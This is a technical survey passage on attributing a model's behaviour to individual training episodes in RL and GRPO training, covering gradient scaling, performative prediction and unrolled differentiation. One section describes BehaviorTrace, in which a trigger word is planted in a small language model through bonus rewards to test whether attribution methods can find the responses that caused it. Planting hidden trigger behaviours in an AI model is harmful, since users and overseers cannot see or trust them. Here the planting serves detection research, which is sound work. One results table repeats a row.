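The dot product of two gradients depends on their lengths as well as on how closely their directions agree. Hammoudeh and Lowd showed that this can badly distort a ranking. They trained networks to distinguish frogs from airplanes on 10,000 photographs, plus 150 images of a handwritten zero labelled as airplanes. These networks always classified a zero as an airplane, while networks trained without the zeros classified new digits almost at random, so the 150 images clearly caused the behaviour.

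None of the standard methods consistently ranked the digits among the five most influential images for a new zero. The networks learned the digits quickly, and their loss on them then fell to almost nothing, often several orders of magnitude below their loss on the photographs. A small loss comes with a small gradient, so the methods gave the digits low influence scores.

Hammoudeh and Lowd's remedy is to scale every gradient to length one. For TracInCP this gives gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS:

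$$\text{GAS}(z) = \sum_t \frac{\eta_t}{b}\, \frac{\nabla f(\theta_t) \cdot g_z(\theta_t)}{\lVert \nabla f(\theta_t)\rVert\, \lVert g_z(\theta_t)\rVert},$$

where $g_z$ is the gradient of the training objective for $z$ and the sum runs over checkpoints. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite ways. GAS put only digits in its top five. In a separate test without planted images, removing the examples that scaled methods ranked highest changed the target prediction at least as much as removing those that the original methods chose.

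A policy gradient also shrinks as the policy becomes confident. In the two-episode example, a rewarded choice of A moves $\theta$ by 0.5 when $P(A)$ is 0.5 but by only 0.01 when $P(A)$ is 0.99. If the score comes from the step that used the episode, the small gradient is accurate because that update moved the policy very little, and scaling it discards correct information. Hammoudeh and Lowd themselves stress that large gradients do have large effects. Scaling is most useful when the score comes from a few later checkpoints instead of the steps at which learning took place.

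The accounting identity also fails for GAS, because cosines do not add up to the change in the target. In GRPO, GAS keeps only the sign of the advantage, not its size. In the group with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the success has an advantage three times as large in magnitude as that of each failure, but after scaling, all four responses have equal weight.

There is still a practical argument for the cosine. LESS found that longer responses have smaller gradients, because the training loss averages over tokens. With dot products, the method selected mostly short texts, and training on them was sometimes worse than training on a random selection. GRPO's objective also averages over the tokens of each response, so dot products probably favour short responses there too.

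### BehaviorTrace

In October 2026, Nautiyal, an independent researcher, released BehaviorTrace, an open test of whether these scores can find the responses that taught a language model a known behaviour. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, learned to answer prompts containing the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT".

Training began with a supervised warm-up of 200 steps on ten examples, which gave the model a first association between the two words. It then ran for 1,000 GRPO steps, each with four prompts and four responses per prompt. During the first 200 GRPO steps, a random half of the responses earned a bonus reward of 8 if they contained QZXBT. An attribution method should find these boosted responses. Nautiyal ran this on three seeds, and the behaviour appeared on all of them.

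The earlier retraining experiment provides evidence that the boosted responses caused the behaviour. Its setup was closely matched, but it gave the bonus throughout training. Removing the boosted responses lowered the share of the 20 test prompts that produced the word by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30, or seven, three and six prompts. Random removal caused no drop. Even without the boosted responses, seed 0 produced the word on about 65% of prompts because of the warm-up. Its share before removal was therefore about 100%, so a small effect from random removal would have been hard to detect.

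This check supports the cause in general, but it does not validate the labels in the main runs, because it used a different bonus schedule and predates Nautiyal's checks for faulty runs. Those checks later caught a run that had silently resumed from an interrupted one and mixed the two runs' data.

### Finding the steps but not the responses

For the first test, Nautiyal stored one compressed gradient per training step. The compression multiplies each parameter's gradient by a random sign and adds it to one of 65,536 buckets, which approximately preserves dot products. An earlier version kept only the gradients of the first 65,536 parameters. These covered the embeddings of only about 43 tokens, none part of the planted behaviour, so its scores could not have detected anything.

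Each method ranked all the responses, and its precision is the share of boosted responses among the top ones, counting as many as there were boosted responses in total. Nautiyal also ranked the steps by the size of their gradient alone, with no reference to the behaviour:

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TracInCP | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| TRAK-style | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
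| TracInCP | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| Chance within the bonus window | 0.472 | 0.468 | 0.432 |
| Best possible with one gradient per step | 0.582 | 0.572 | 0.551 |

Every method does more than four times as well as chance, but on two of the three seeds the control, gradient size alone, does at least as well as the best targeted method. Someone who knew only that the bonus applied in the first 200 steps would have beaten every method in the table by picking responses from those steps at random.

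When Nautiyal restricted the ranking to the bonus window, all methods and random scores fell to within about 0.03 of chance. This is partly because, by design, all 16 responses in a step share one gradient, so no method could separate the boosted responses from the rest. A baseline limited to recent responses, as a local score is, found none of the boosted ones because the bonus had ended long before.

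### Why gradient size finds the bonus

GRPO's normalisation explains why the control does so well. In any group whose rewards differ, the squared advantages add up to the group size:

$$\sum_i \hat A_i^2 = \frac{\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2}{\frac{1}{G}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2} = G.$$

Implementations that use the sample standard deviation get $G-1$ instead. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero. Otherwise, the sum of squared advantages depends only on the group's size, not on how much the rewards differ. Four responses with rewards of 8, 8, 0 and 0 have advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1, and so do four with rewards of 0.01, 0.01, 0 and 0.

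In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case from a model that recommends films. If the reward is the share of people who suggested a title, a list that matches a title suggested by only one of 40 people can receive the same advantage as a list that matches a title all 40 suggested.

The bonus enlarges the gradient mainly by making rewards differ in groups where they would otherwise be equal. If each of $G$ responses independently has probability $p$ of earning a reward, the chance of a mixed group is

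$$1 - (1-p)^G - p^G,$$

as *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives it. On seed 0 about 47% of the responses in the window received the bonus, so about 87% of groups would vary even if the responses were otherwise equally good. After step 200, groups of equally good responses contribute nothing, because BehaviorTrace uses no KL penalty.

A step's gradient therefore tends to be larger when more of its groups varied. The relation is loose, since the size of each response's log-probability gradient also matters, but it is enough to distinguish most steps with a bonus from most steps without one. Distinguishing them doesn't show which direction the updates pushed the model.

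GAS does not solve the problem. Scaling evens out the lengths of nonzero gradients, but a step with no gradient has no direction to compare, so it still ranks below every step with a positive cosine. Changing the training algorithm might not help either. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that the variant Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation. The advantages in the example would then be 4 and −4, and gradient size might reveal the bonus window even more clearly.

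### Scores for single responses

Nautiyal computed a separate gradient for each response to distinguish responses within a step. The training logs had stored only hashes of the text, so the test used new responses from the checkpoint at step 100. The label also changed, from whether a response had earned a bonus to whether it contained the word. The test measured AUC, the share of pairs from the same group in which the score ranks the response with the word above the one without it. Chance level is 0.5.

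The competing explanation here is fluency, the average log-probability that the model assigns to the tokens of a response. On all three seeds, fluency did at least as well as every gradient score computed on the same responses. On seed 2, for example, fluency had an AUC of 0.724, compared with 0.721 for gradient size and 0.669 for GAS.

By step 100, between 82% and 93% of responses contained the word, so a response without it had a low probability under the model. Any score that tracks how typical a response is will therefore also seem to detect the behaviour.

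Nautiyal then removed the part of each score that fluency could predict. The target was the gradient of a sentence containing the word minus the gradient of the same sentence with a neutral word in its place. These are the resulting AUCs, with 95% intervals:

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GAS | 0.486 (0.415–0.570) | 0.624 (0.548–0.700) | 0.629 (0.573–0.688) |
| Gradient size alone | 0.726 (0.655–0.787) | 0.524 (0.428–0.615) | 0.737 (0.684–0.789) |

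The three seeds support different conclusions. Seed 0 suggests that gradient size identifies the behaviour and direction does not, seed 1 suggests the reverse, and on seed 2 both work. Before the experiment, Nautiyal had required GAS to clearly beat both chance and gradient size. GAS did not do so on any seed, although on seed 1 it failed only because its interval was 0.152 wide and the limit was 0.15.

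When new responses were drawn from the same seed 1 checkpoint, GAS fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is no longer distinguishable from chance. The intervals in the table don't include this variation, because they come from resampling groups within a single draw. The gradient of the planted word's own tokens was more consistent across seeds, which suggests that averaging over a whole response hides much of the signal.

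### How far the results reach

BehaviorTrace is good evidence that scoring well above chance proves little in GRPO training, but weaker evidence that gradient attribution cannot work. It covers one small model, one training algorithm and one planted word, and all its response-level results come from step 100. Only GAS was tested at the response level with fluency controls, so TracInCP and TRAK might do better on that test. The fluency correction was linear and may not have removed all of fluency's effect.

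The planted word also makes the task unusual, because a text search combined with the advantage finds the boosted responses almost perfectly, making attribution unnecessary. Attribution would be more valuable for a behaviour that looks nothing like its cause, but the experiment does not include one.

The boosted responses may not be the right ground truth either. Half of the responses were eligible for the bonus and 43–47% received it, which implies that most of the unboosted responses in the window also contained the word. Their advantages were often negative, so they pushed the model away from the word while their boosted siblings pushed the model towards it. A method that looks for responses resembling the behaviour would find both kinds. The advantage distinguishes them, but GAS used gradients without it at the response level.

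Nautiyal turns the findings into a checklist for anyone who evaluates attribution in reinforcement learning:

- Compare every method with a ranking by gradient size alone.
- Before setting a threshold for success, work out the best score that the design allows and how far it lies above chance.
- Confirm that the stored gradients cover the parameters and tokens involved in the behaviour.
- Build the target from places where the behaviour occurs in real responses, because a made-up continuation can have a different gradient.
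- Include fluency as a baseline and control for it in the results.
- Repeat the test on several training seeds and several draws of responses.

Apart from the repeated training runs, these precautions take little effort, and the first would have exposed the misleading step-level result immediately. However, the list does not require retraining without the boosted responses, so a method could pass all six checks by recognising those responses and still predict poorly what would happen without them. An LDS test on the same planted behaviour would directly measure the accuracy of those predictions, and the software already records which responses to remove.

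## Performative prediction: models that change the data they are trained on

Gradient scores leave out an episode's effect on later data. A theory of the same feedback in supervised learning helps show when this omission matters. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a loan applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the bank later retrains its model on the repayment records, the new model learns from data that the earlier one helped produce.

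### Stable and optimal models

The **distribution map** $D(\theta)$ gives the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$. The map itself doesn't change over time, so using the same model twice gives the same distribution. The performative risk is a model's average loss on the data it brings about:

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right].$$

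A **performatively optimal** model has the lowest performative risk. A **performatively stable** model $\theta_S$ has the lowest loss of all models on the data that $\theta_S$ itself brings about:

$$\theta_S = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_S)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right].$$

Retraining a stable model on its own data returns the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the stable point and the optimum can differ. A feature $x$ is either 1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability $\frac12 + \theta x$, and the actual probability is $\frac12 + \mu x + \varepsilon\theta x$, so a prediction further from $\frac12$ makes the coin more biased. With squared loss, the stable point is $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimum is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

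If $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.2, the stable model has $\theta = 0.25$. For $x = 1$ it predicts heads with probability 0.75, which is correct. The optimal model has $\theta = 0.33$ and predicts 0.83, although the actual probability is 0.77. Its probabilities are less accurate, but they make the coin easier to predict, which lowers the average loss from 0.1875 to 0.1833.

### When retraining converges

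Repeated retraining fits each new model to the data that the previous one brought about. Three constants determine whether it settles down:

- The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how much the data distribution changes per unit of change in the parameters. The distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move probability to turn one into the other.
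- The smoothness constant $\beta$ limits how fast the loss gradient changes with the parameters or the data.
- The strong convexity constant $\alpha$ is the least upward curvature that the loss has in any direction.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that each retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\alpha$. If

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\alpha}{\beta},$$

this factor is below one, and retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model.

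Without such a condition there may be no stable point. Suppose the outcome is always 0 when $\theta$ is at least ½ and always 1 when it is lower. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Ordinary convexity does not guarantee that retraining converges either. Perdomo and colleagues give a linear loss for which retraining jumps between 1 and −1 at any sensitivity above zero.

They also limit the distance between any stable point and any optimum:

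$$\lVert \theta_{\text{opt}} - \theta_S \rVert \le \frac{2 L_z \varepsilon}{\alpha},$$

where $L_z$ is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. If the data barely respond to the model, or the loss is strongly curved, a stable model is close to optimal.

These conditions are stricter than many problems require. In a simulation with 18,357 loan records, applicants changed three of their features to get a better credit score. Retraining by single gradient steps converged at low sensitivities, even though no setting met the theorem's condition for that method.

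### On-policy training in these terms

Perdomo and colleagues note that reinforcement learning is a case of performative prediction, because the policy determines the distribution of states and actions. The parts correspond as follows:

| Performative prediction | On-policy training |
|---|---|
| Model parameters | Policy parameters |
| Distribution map | Distribution of episodes for each policy |
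| Sample from the current distribution | The round's buffer |
| Loss on a data point | Negative log-probability of an action, weighted by its advantage |
| Retraining | The update at the end of a round |
| Stable point | A policy whose average update on its own episodes is zero |

Training a language model on a fixed list of prompts fits a special case that *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) calls outcome performativity. The model affects the outcomes (responses) but not the inputs (prompts), and the outcome for an input depends only on the model's output for that input. An episode can still affect responses to other prompts, because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt.

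Ordinary retraining treats the current data as given, so it can settle at a point that is stable but not optimal. The policy-gradient formula instead accounts for the fact that changing the policy changes how often it chooses each action. With accurate advantages and a fixed environment, the average update is the gradient of expected return, so it is zero only where a small change in the policy has no first-order effect on return.

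The convergence theorem does not apply to policy training, which violates its assumptions. The advantage-weighted loss is not convex even for a policy that stores a separate score for every action, because a negative advantage turns a convex term into a concave one. A neural network adds further nonconvexity. For nonconvex losses, *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss* (2024) replaces stability with the weaker condition that the average gradient be zero on the model's own data. Xie (2025), in *SPRINT-SVRG*, proves convergence to a neighbourhood of such a point, which is larger when the data are more sensitive to the model. Several such points may exist, and the theory doesn't determine which one training will reach.

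*Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) defines the distribution map as a function of the network's predictions instead of its parameters. This definition suits policies because two networks with the same action probabilities generate the same distribution of episodes.

A training round also takes only a few gradient steps instead of refitting the policy completely, but this is less of an obstacle. *Stochastic Approximation with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (Cutler, Díaz and Drusvyatskiy, 2022) proves convergence for gradient steps on single samples under essentially the same condition as for full retraining. The proof still assumes strong convexity and step sizes that shrink towards zero. With a constant learning rate, sampling noise keeps moving the policy.

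Perdomo and colleagues' finite-sample result also guarantees only that the model ends up near the stable point. The number of samples it requires grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, so the guarantee is useless in practice for responses hundreds of tokens long.

The framework also assumes that the current parameters determine what happens next. In PPO, the next update depends on the policy, the critic and the optimiser's running averages, so an episode's effect can persist in any of them.

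### Lasting changes and single episodes

The framework has a consequence for influence that its authors do not draw, but it follows from a short derivation. Suppose the data have mean $\mu + \varepsilon\theta$ and a model with squared loss estimates that mean. Each refit gives

$$\theta_{t+1} = \mu + \varepsilon\theta_t,$$

which converges to $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ if $\varepsilon$ is between 0 and 1. With $\mu = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the stable point is 2.

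For a model at this point, $\mu$ could rise permanently by 0.1, for example because a change in the reward program affects every later episode. Alternatively, a single unusual episode could raise the average of one round's data by 0.1. An influence estimate that treats the data as fixed predicts that $\theta$ changes by 0.1 in both cases.

| Refits since the change began | Effect of the lasting change | Effect of the single episode |
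|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.194 | 0.006 |
| In the limit | 0.200 | 0 |

The fixed-data estimate is correct after one refit. Over many refits, the effect of the lasting change grows to twice the estimate, because the model's response to the change shifts the data further in the same direction. The single episode's effect halves with every refit and approaches zero.

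The lasting effect is the sum of the fading ones, 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + ... = 0.2. A kind of episode that occurs in every round can therefore have a large effect on the final policy even if each occurrence has almost none. This matters for the choice between explaining and filtering, because a filter that removes the same kind of episode in every round makes a lasting change, which the leave-one-out effect of a single early episode would greatly understate.

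A replay counterfactual would miss the feedback entirely in this example. Each refit depends only on its current data, so with recorded data the deleted episode has no effect after the second refit. The remaining 0.05 comes entirely from the sampling effect.

With small gradient steps, some of the effect also survives in the parameters. If each round moves $\theta$ a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the current data mean, the difference between the normal and altered runs shrinks each round by the factor

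$$1 - \eta + \eta\varepsilon.$$

The term $1-\eta$ is the fraction of the effect that remains after one round when the data are fixed, and $\eta\varepsilon$ comes from the change in the data. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, 95% of the effect remains after one later round, compared with 90% under replay. After 20 rounds, 36% remains, compared with 12% under replay.

A sampling effect that hardly matters over one later round can thus account for most of what remains after 20 rounds. This limits what we can conclude from the two-round test by Liu and colleagues, in which including the sampling effect made almost no difference. We can't use the example to estimate how large the effect is in PPO, because its sensitivity of 0.5 is arbitrary.

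### Feedback can change the ranking

With several parameters, feedback can strengthen some influences and weaken others. Cutler and colleagues describe the behaviour near a stable point with the matrix

$$W = \underbrace{H}_{\text{data fixed}} + \underbrace{K}_{\text{data respond}}.$$

$H$ is the Hessian of the average loss on the stable model's data. $K$ measures how the average gradient changes when only the data distribution responds to a change in the parameters. Cutler and colleagues use $W$ to calculate the uncertainty of the averaged parameters, not to attribute influence. But the derivation of the influence function still works when the data respond to the model, if $W$ replaces $H$. A lasting change with gradient $g$ then shifts the stable point by $-W^{-1}g$ per unit of weight. In the one-parameter example, $H$ is 1, $K$ is $-\varepsilon$, and the inverse of $W$ is the familiar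 $1/(1-\varepsilon)$.

Cutler and colleagues give a case with two parameters, in which raising either parameter by one unit raises the mean of the other's data by $\rho$. Suppose $\rho = 0.5$. If a change would raise both parameters by 0.1 on fixed data, feedback doubles each shift to 0.2. If a change would raise one parameter and lower the other by 0.1, feedback reduces each shift to 0.067. Scores that ignore feedback would rank the two changes as equal, although the first has three times the effect of the second.

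### When a single episode has a lasting effect

In the examples so far, a single episode's effect fades because retraining leads to the same place from every starting point. This also happens with the two-action policy, where A earns a reward and B does not. $P(A)$ approaches 1 with or without the first episode, so that episode's average influence, which is 0.113 after two choices, would shrink towards zero in a longer run. Sampling noise can still make two particular runs differ at any given time, but the averages over many runs converge.

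A single episode can have a lasting effect only where training does not contract to one point. If we reverse the example with no stable point, so that the outcome is always 1 when $\theta$ is at least ½ and always 0 when it is lower, then 0 and 1 are both stable. If one episode raises $\theta$ from 0.48 to 0.52, retraining moves the model to 1 instead of 0, and it stays there. The same episode at $\theta = 0.8$ would have no lasting effect. The episode's influence therefore depends on when it occurs, and a first-order estimate would miss it because the final model jumps from 0 to 1 as $\theta$ crosses ½.

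An effect can also last because later updates don't reverse it. If two ways of writing an answer earn the same reward, the average update doesn't favour either one. BehaviorTrace is probably such a case. It used no KL penalty, so a planted word that did not affect the ordinary reward could remain after the bonus ended. A KL penalty acts similarly to strong convexity and should make the effects of single episodes fade faster.

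Real training also stops after a finite number of rounds. If 95% of an effect survives each round, an episode collected 10 rounds before the end keeps 60% of its initial effect, while one collected 100 rounds before the end keeps 0.6%.

### When the environment responds to the policy

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, study a stronger form of feedback. In ordinary on-policy training, the policy changes which states and actions appear in the data, but the environment's rules stay the same. In their setting, the rewards and the transitions between states also depend on the policy. For example, a recommender system may change how its users behave, and a self-driving car may change how pedestrians and other drivers respond.

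A policy is performatively stable if no other policy would earn more reward in the environment that the first policy creates. It is performatively optimal if no other policy would earn more when each is evaluated in the environment it creates itself. The two conditions are equivalent in a fixed environment, so any gap between them comes from the environment's response to the policy.

Mandal and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions. If the policy chooses action $a$ with probability $\theta$, $a$ earns $\frac12 - \varepsilon\theta$ and $b$ earns $\frac12 + \varepsilon\theta$. Always choosing $b$ is stable and earns $\frac12$ per step. Choosing $a$ a quarter of the time earns $\frac12 + \varepsilon/8$, because it raises the reward for $b$. This policy is not stable, since always choosing $b$ would earn more in the environment it creates.

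Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated optimisation converges if the environment responds smoothly and the objective includes enough regularisation. In a grid world where other agents could override the learner's moves, training failed to converge when these agents reacted too abruptly to changes in the policy or when the regularisation was too weak. Gradient steps worked only if they were small. These results are for methods that optimise how often the policy visits each state and action. Mandal and colleagues warn that policy-gradient methods, which change the policy directly, might not converge to a stable point in a changing environment.

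More recent work aims for the optimal policy. *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) derives a version of the policy-gradient theorem that includes the environment's response. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the same goal. Neither method attributes the result to single episodes. Doing so would run into the limit that Rege found for environments whose response to the policy is unknown.

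Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, studies environments that can respond to the policy in any way, even abruptly. The paper considers mixtures of policies, which draw one policy at random for each episode. A learning algorithm can always produce a mixture that approaches local stability, meaning that no small change to the policies would help to first order. Global stability requires that no other policy would do better on average in the environments the mixture creates, and Mandal gives a case in which no mixture comes close to this.

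Local stability weights each state by how often the current policies visit it, while global stability weights it by how often the alternative policy would. A policy can therefore appear stable on its own data even though a better strategy exists in states it rarely reaches. An unusual episode that reaches those states could plausibly have a lasting influence, because it could move training towards a different stable point.

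## Differentiating through later updates and later sampling

Later updates can shrink, enlarge or redirect the change that an episode makes to the parameters. TracIn does not account for this, but unrolled differentiation does, by following the change through every later update. Researchers developed unrolled differentiation for fixed datasets, so applying it to on-policy training requires an extra term for the resulting change in later data.

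### Unrolled differentiation on fixed data

*Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) defines an example's influence by comparing two runs of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes gradient steps on random minibatches. In this supervised-learning version of the replay counterfactual, both runs start from the same parameters and use the same minibatches, but one leaves out the example's gradient.

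Let $D_t$ be the difference between the two runs' parameters before step $t$, normal minus altered. The step that uses the example creates the difference. After that, both runs see the same data but compute their gradients at slightly different parameters. To first order these gradients differ by $H_t D_t$, where $H_t$ is the Hessian of the minibatch loss, so

$$D_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta_t H_t)\, D_t.$$

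Each step multiplies the difference along a direction of curvature $\sigma$ by $1 - \eta_t\sigma$, so the difference grows where the loss curves downwards ($\sigma < 0$).

Following $D_t$ forwards takes a separate calculation for every example, so Hara and colleagues work backwards. They start with the target's gradient at the final parameters, $u = \nabla f(\theta_T)$. An example's score for each step is the dot product of $u$ with the parameter change the example caused at that step. They then replace $u$ with $(I - \eta_t H_t)u$ and move to the previous step. One backward pass scores all the examples, and they can compute $H_t u$ without storing the Hessian.

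Hara and colleagues tested this on sets of 200 examples, small enough that they could retrain the model without each example in turn. They used Kendall's tau to measure agreement between the estimated and retrained rankings. It is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. For logistic regression, the average was at least 0.93 on all three datasets. For small neural networks, it was 0.75 on census records and 0.45 on handwritten digits, compared with 0.54 and 0.27 for influence functions. Unrolling was therefore more accurate than influence functions on these networks, but far from exact.

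The backward pass needs the parameters from every step, which takes too much memory for large models. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, knew of no exact unrolling on a model with more than 300,000 parameters. Their method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each. A segment of $K$ steps then multiplies an earlier difference by about

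$$\exp(-\eta K \bar H),$$

where $\bar H$ is the segment's average Hessian. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, a difference in a direction of curvature 1 shrinks to 0.00005 of its size, while 90% remains in a direction of curvature 0.01. Early data therefore have lasting effects mainly in directions where the loss is nearly flat.

SOURCE used six checkpoints in most experiments and predicted the effect of removing subsets of the training data better than TracIn, TRAK and influence functions on almost every task. It also did well when Bae and colleagues trained a network on one dataset and then another, and attributed the network's final behaviour to the first dataset. This setup resembles on-policy training, where each round has its own buffer, but SOURCE assumes that removing an example from the first dataset would not change the second.

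*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative exactly. It fixes all random choices, so that the final model depends only on the weights of the training examples, and differentiates the target with respect to those weights. REPLAY, the algorithm that computes this derivative, called a metagradient, saves a limited number of checkpoints and reruns the steps between them when it needs the intermediate parameters. It also accounts for changes in Adam's running averages, which the SGD formula leaves out.

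When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the training data, the predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for a language model with 2 billion parameters. Earlier methods reached about 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than chance on the language model. These results require the trained model to change smoothly with the weights, which many standard training procedures don't guarantee. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) therefore modifies training so that metagradients are useful for prediction.

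*GUILD* (2026) applies MAGIC to whole trajectories in imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy demonstrated behaviour. This gives every trajectory a score, but MAGIC's derivative omits the policy's effect on which trajectories it generates next.

### Why fixed random numbers hide the sampling effect

If the training program includes the policy's sampling and its random numbers are fixed, the whole run can be differentiated. For discrete actions, this gives only the replay effect, which is 0.079 in the two-episode example, because an ordinary derivative does not capture a switch from one action to another.

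The average over possible draws does change smoothly, because the action probabilities do. Its derivative comes from the score-function identity. Let $P(x \mid \beta)$ be the probability that a policy with parameters $\beta$ generates record $x$, and let $g(x)$ be the gradient that training computes from it. Then

$$\nabla_\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P(\cdot \mid \beta)}[g(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P(\cdot \mid \beta)}\left[g(x)\, \nabla_\beta \log P(x \mid \beta)^\top\right].$$

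If a change in the policy makes a record 1% more likely, its gradient counts 1% more in the average. The vector $\nabla_\beta \log P(x \mid \beta)$ gives the direction that makes the record more likely. Statisticians call this vector the score of the record, but we call it the likelihood gradient to avoid confusion with influence scores.

This term also appears in meta-reinforcement learning, where developers look for an initial policy that can learn a new task from a few updates. The updates start from the initial policy, which also collects the data for them. *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Stadie, Yang and colleagues, 2018) argued that an existing method, MAML, neglected the initial policy's effect on data collection. The paper's version, E-MAML, adds a term that favours initial episodes from which the policy learns well.

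The same issue arises when several agents learn together, because one agent's actions change the data from which the others learn. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (LOLA; Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2018) lets an agent differentiate through its opponent's next update. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two LOLA agents learned to cooperate conditionally, while agents that ignored each other's learning did not. *DiCE* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2018) made such derivatives easier to program by multiplying terms by a factor that always equals 1 but whose derivative is the likelihood gradient, so standard software produces the sampling terms automatically.

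These methods differentiate with respect to a policy's parameters. RL-IF, from Liu and colleagues, uses the same kind of term to differentiate with respect to the weight of one training record.

### Deriving RL-IF

Suppose round $t$ has $M$ updates. The parameters $\theta_{t,0}$ generate the round's buffer, and $\theta_{t,j}$ are the parameters after update $j$. For a minibatch $B_{t,j}^{\text{mini}}$ of $b$ records,

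$$\theta_{t,j} = \theta_{t,j-1} + \frac{\eta_t}{b}\sum_{x \in B_{t,j}^{\text{mini}}} g(\theta_{t,j-1}, x),$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the PPO objective for one record. As in RL-LOO, the unit of attribution is one occurrence $z$ of a record in one minibatch, here minibatch $l$ of round $k$. Give this occurrence the weight $w$ and let $D_{t,j}$ be the derivative of $\theta_{t,j}$ with respect to $w$ at $w = 1$.

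The derivation has four steps:

1. The update that uses $z$ creates the change $D_{k,l} = \frac{\eta_k}{b}\, g(\theta_{k,l-1}, z)$.
2. For the rest of round $k$ the buffer is fixed, so each update multiplies the change by a matrix: $D_{k,j} = A_{k,j} D_{k,j-1}$, with $A_{k,j} = I - \eta_k H_{k,j}$. Here $H_{k,j}$ is the average Hessian of the loss, which is the PPO objective with its sign reversed.
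3. In later rounds the policy that collects the buffer has changed too, which adds a term: $D_{t,j} = A_{t,j} D_{t,j-1} + B_{t,j} D_{t,0}$.
4. The influence of $z$ is approximately $\nabla f(\theta_{\text{final}})^\top D_{\text{final}}$.

The matrix $A$ carries the optimization effect and $B$ the sampling effect. The score-function identity gives

$$B_{t,j} = \frac{\eta_t}{b}\sum_{x \in B_{t,j}^{\text{mini}}} g(\theta_{t,j-1}, x)\, \nabla \log P_t(x \mid \theta_{t,0})^\top.$$

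$B$ multiplies $D_{t,0}$ because the policy at the start of the round collects the whole buffer. The updates within a round don't change that buffer.

Liu and colleagues call the complete estimator RL-IF-full. The version that sets $B$ to zero is RL-IF-opt.

### One backward pass

RL-IF uses the same backward procedure as Hara and colleagues' method. Starting from the target's gradient at the end of training, it gives each record in a minibatch the score

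$$I(x) = \frac{\eta_t}{b}\, u \cdot g(\theta_{t,j-1}, x)$$

and then multiplies $u$ by $A_{t,j}$. When it reaches the start of a round, it adds the sampling contributions from all the round's minibatches. Each minibatch contributes

$$B_{t,j}^\top u = \sum_{x \in B_{t,j}^{\text{mini}}} I(x)\, \nabla \log P_t(x \mid \theta_{t,0}).$$

Unlike TracIn, this formula credits an earlier record for making a later record more likely, in proportion to the later record's own influence.

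In the two-episode example, the second choice of A has a first-order influence of 0.078 on the final $P(A)$. Learning from the first episode raises the log-probability of that second choice by 0.189, to first order. The product, 0.015, is the first episode's sampling effect in this run. Adding it to the replay influence of 0.079 gives an RL-IF score of 0.094.

If the second choice had been B, there would have been no second update and no sampling contribution. Averaging over both possible choices gives:

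| Effect of the first episode | First-order estimate | Full removal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Second choice as recorded | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| Optimization effect, averaged | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Sampling effect, averaged | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| Total, averaged | 0.104 | 0.113 |

The first-order estimate is about 5% too low for the optimization effect and about a third too low for the sampling effect. The table's averaged estimates are derivatives of the exact average. The RL-IF scores average slightly lower, at 0.103, because RL-IF also estimates the second episode's influence to first order.

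RL-IF computes the product $H_{t,j}u$ at every update and needs the intermediate parameters, which it could rebuild from checkpoints as REPLAY does. The sampling term needs only the scores $I(x)$ and the likelihood gradients. On Ant, scoring with RL-IF-opt took 15.9 seconds per round, compared with 19.1 seconds for ordinary data collection and training. For a language model, Liu and colleagues reduced the computation by replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which omits some of the Hessian's second-derivative terms.

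### Effects missing from the sampling term

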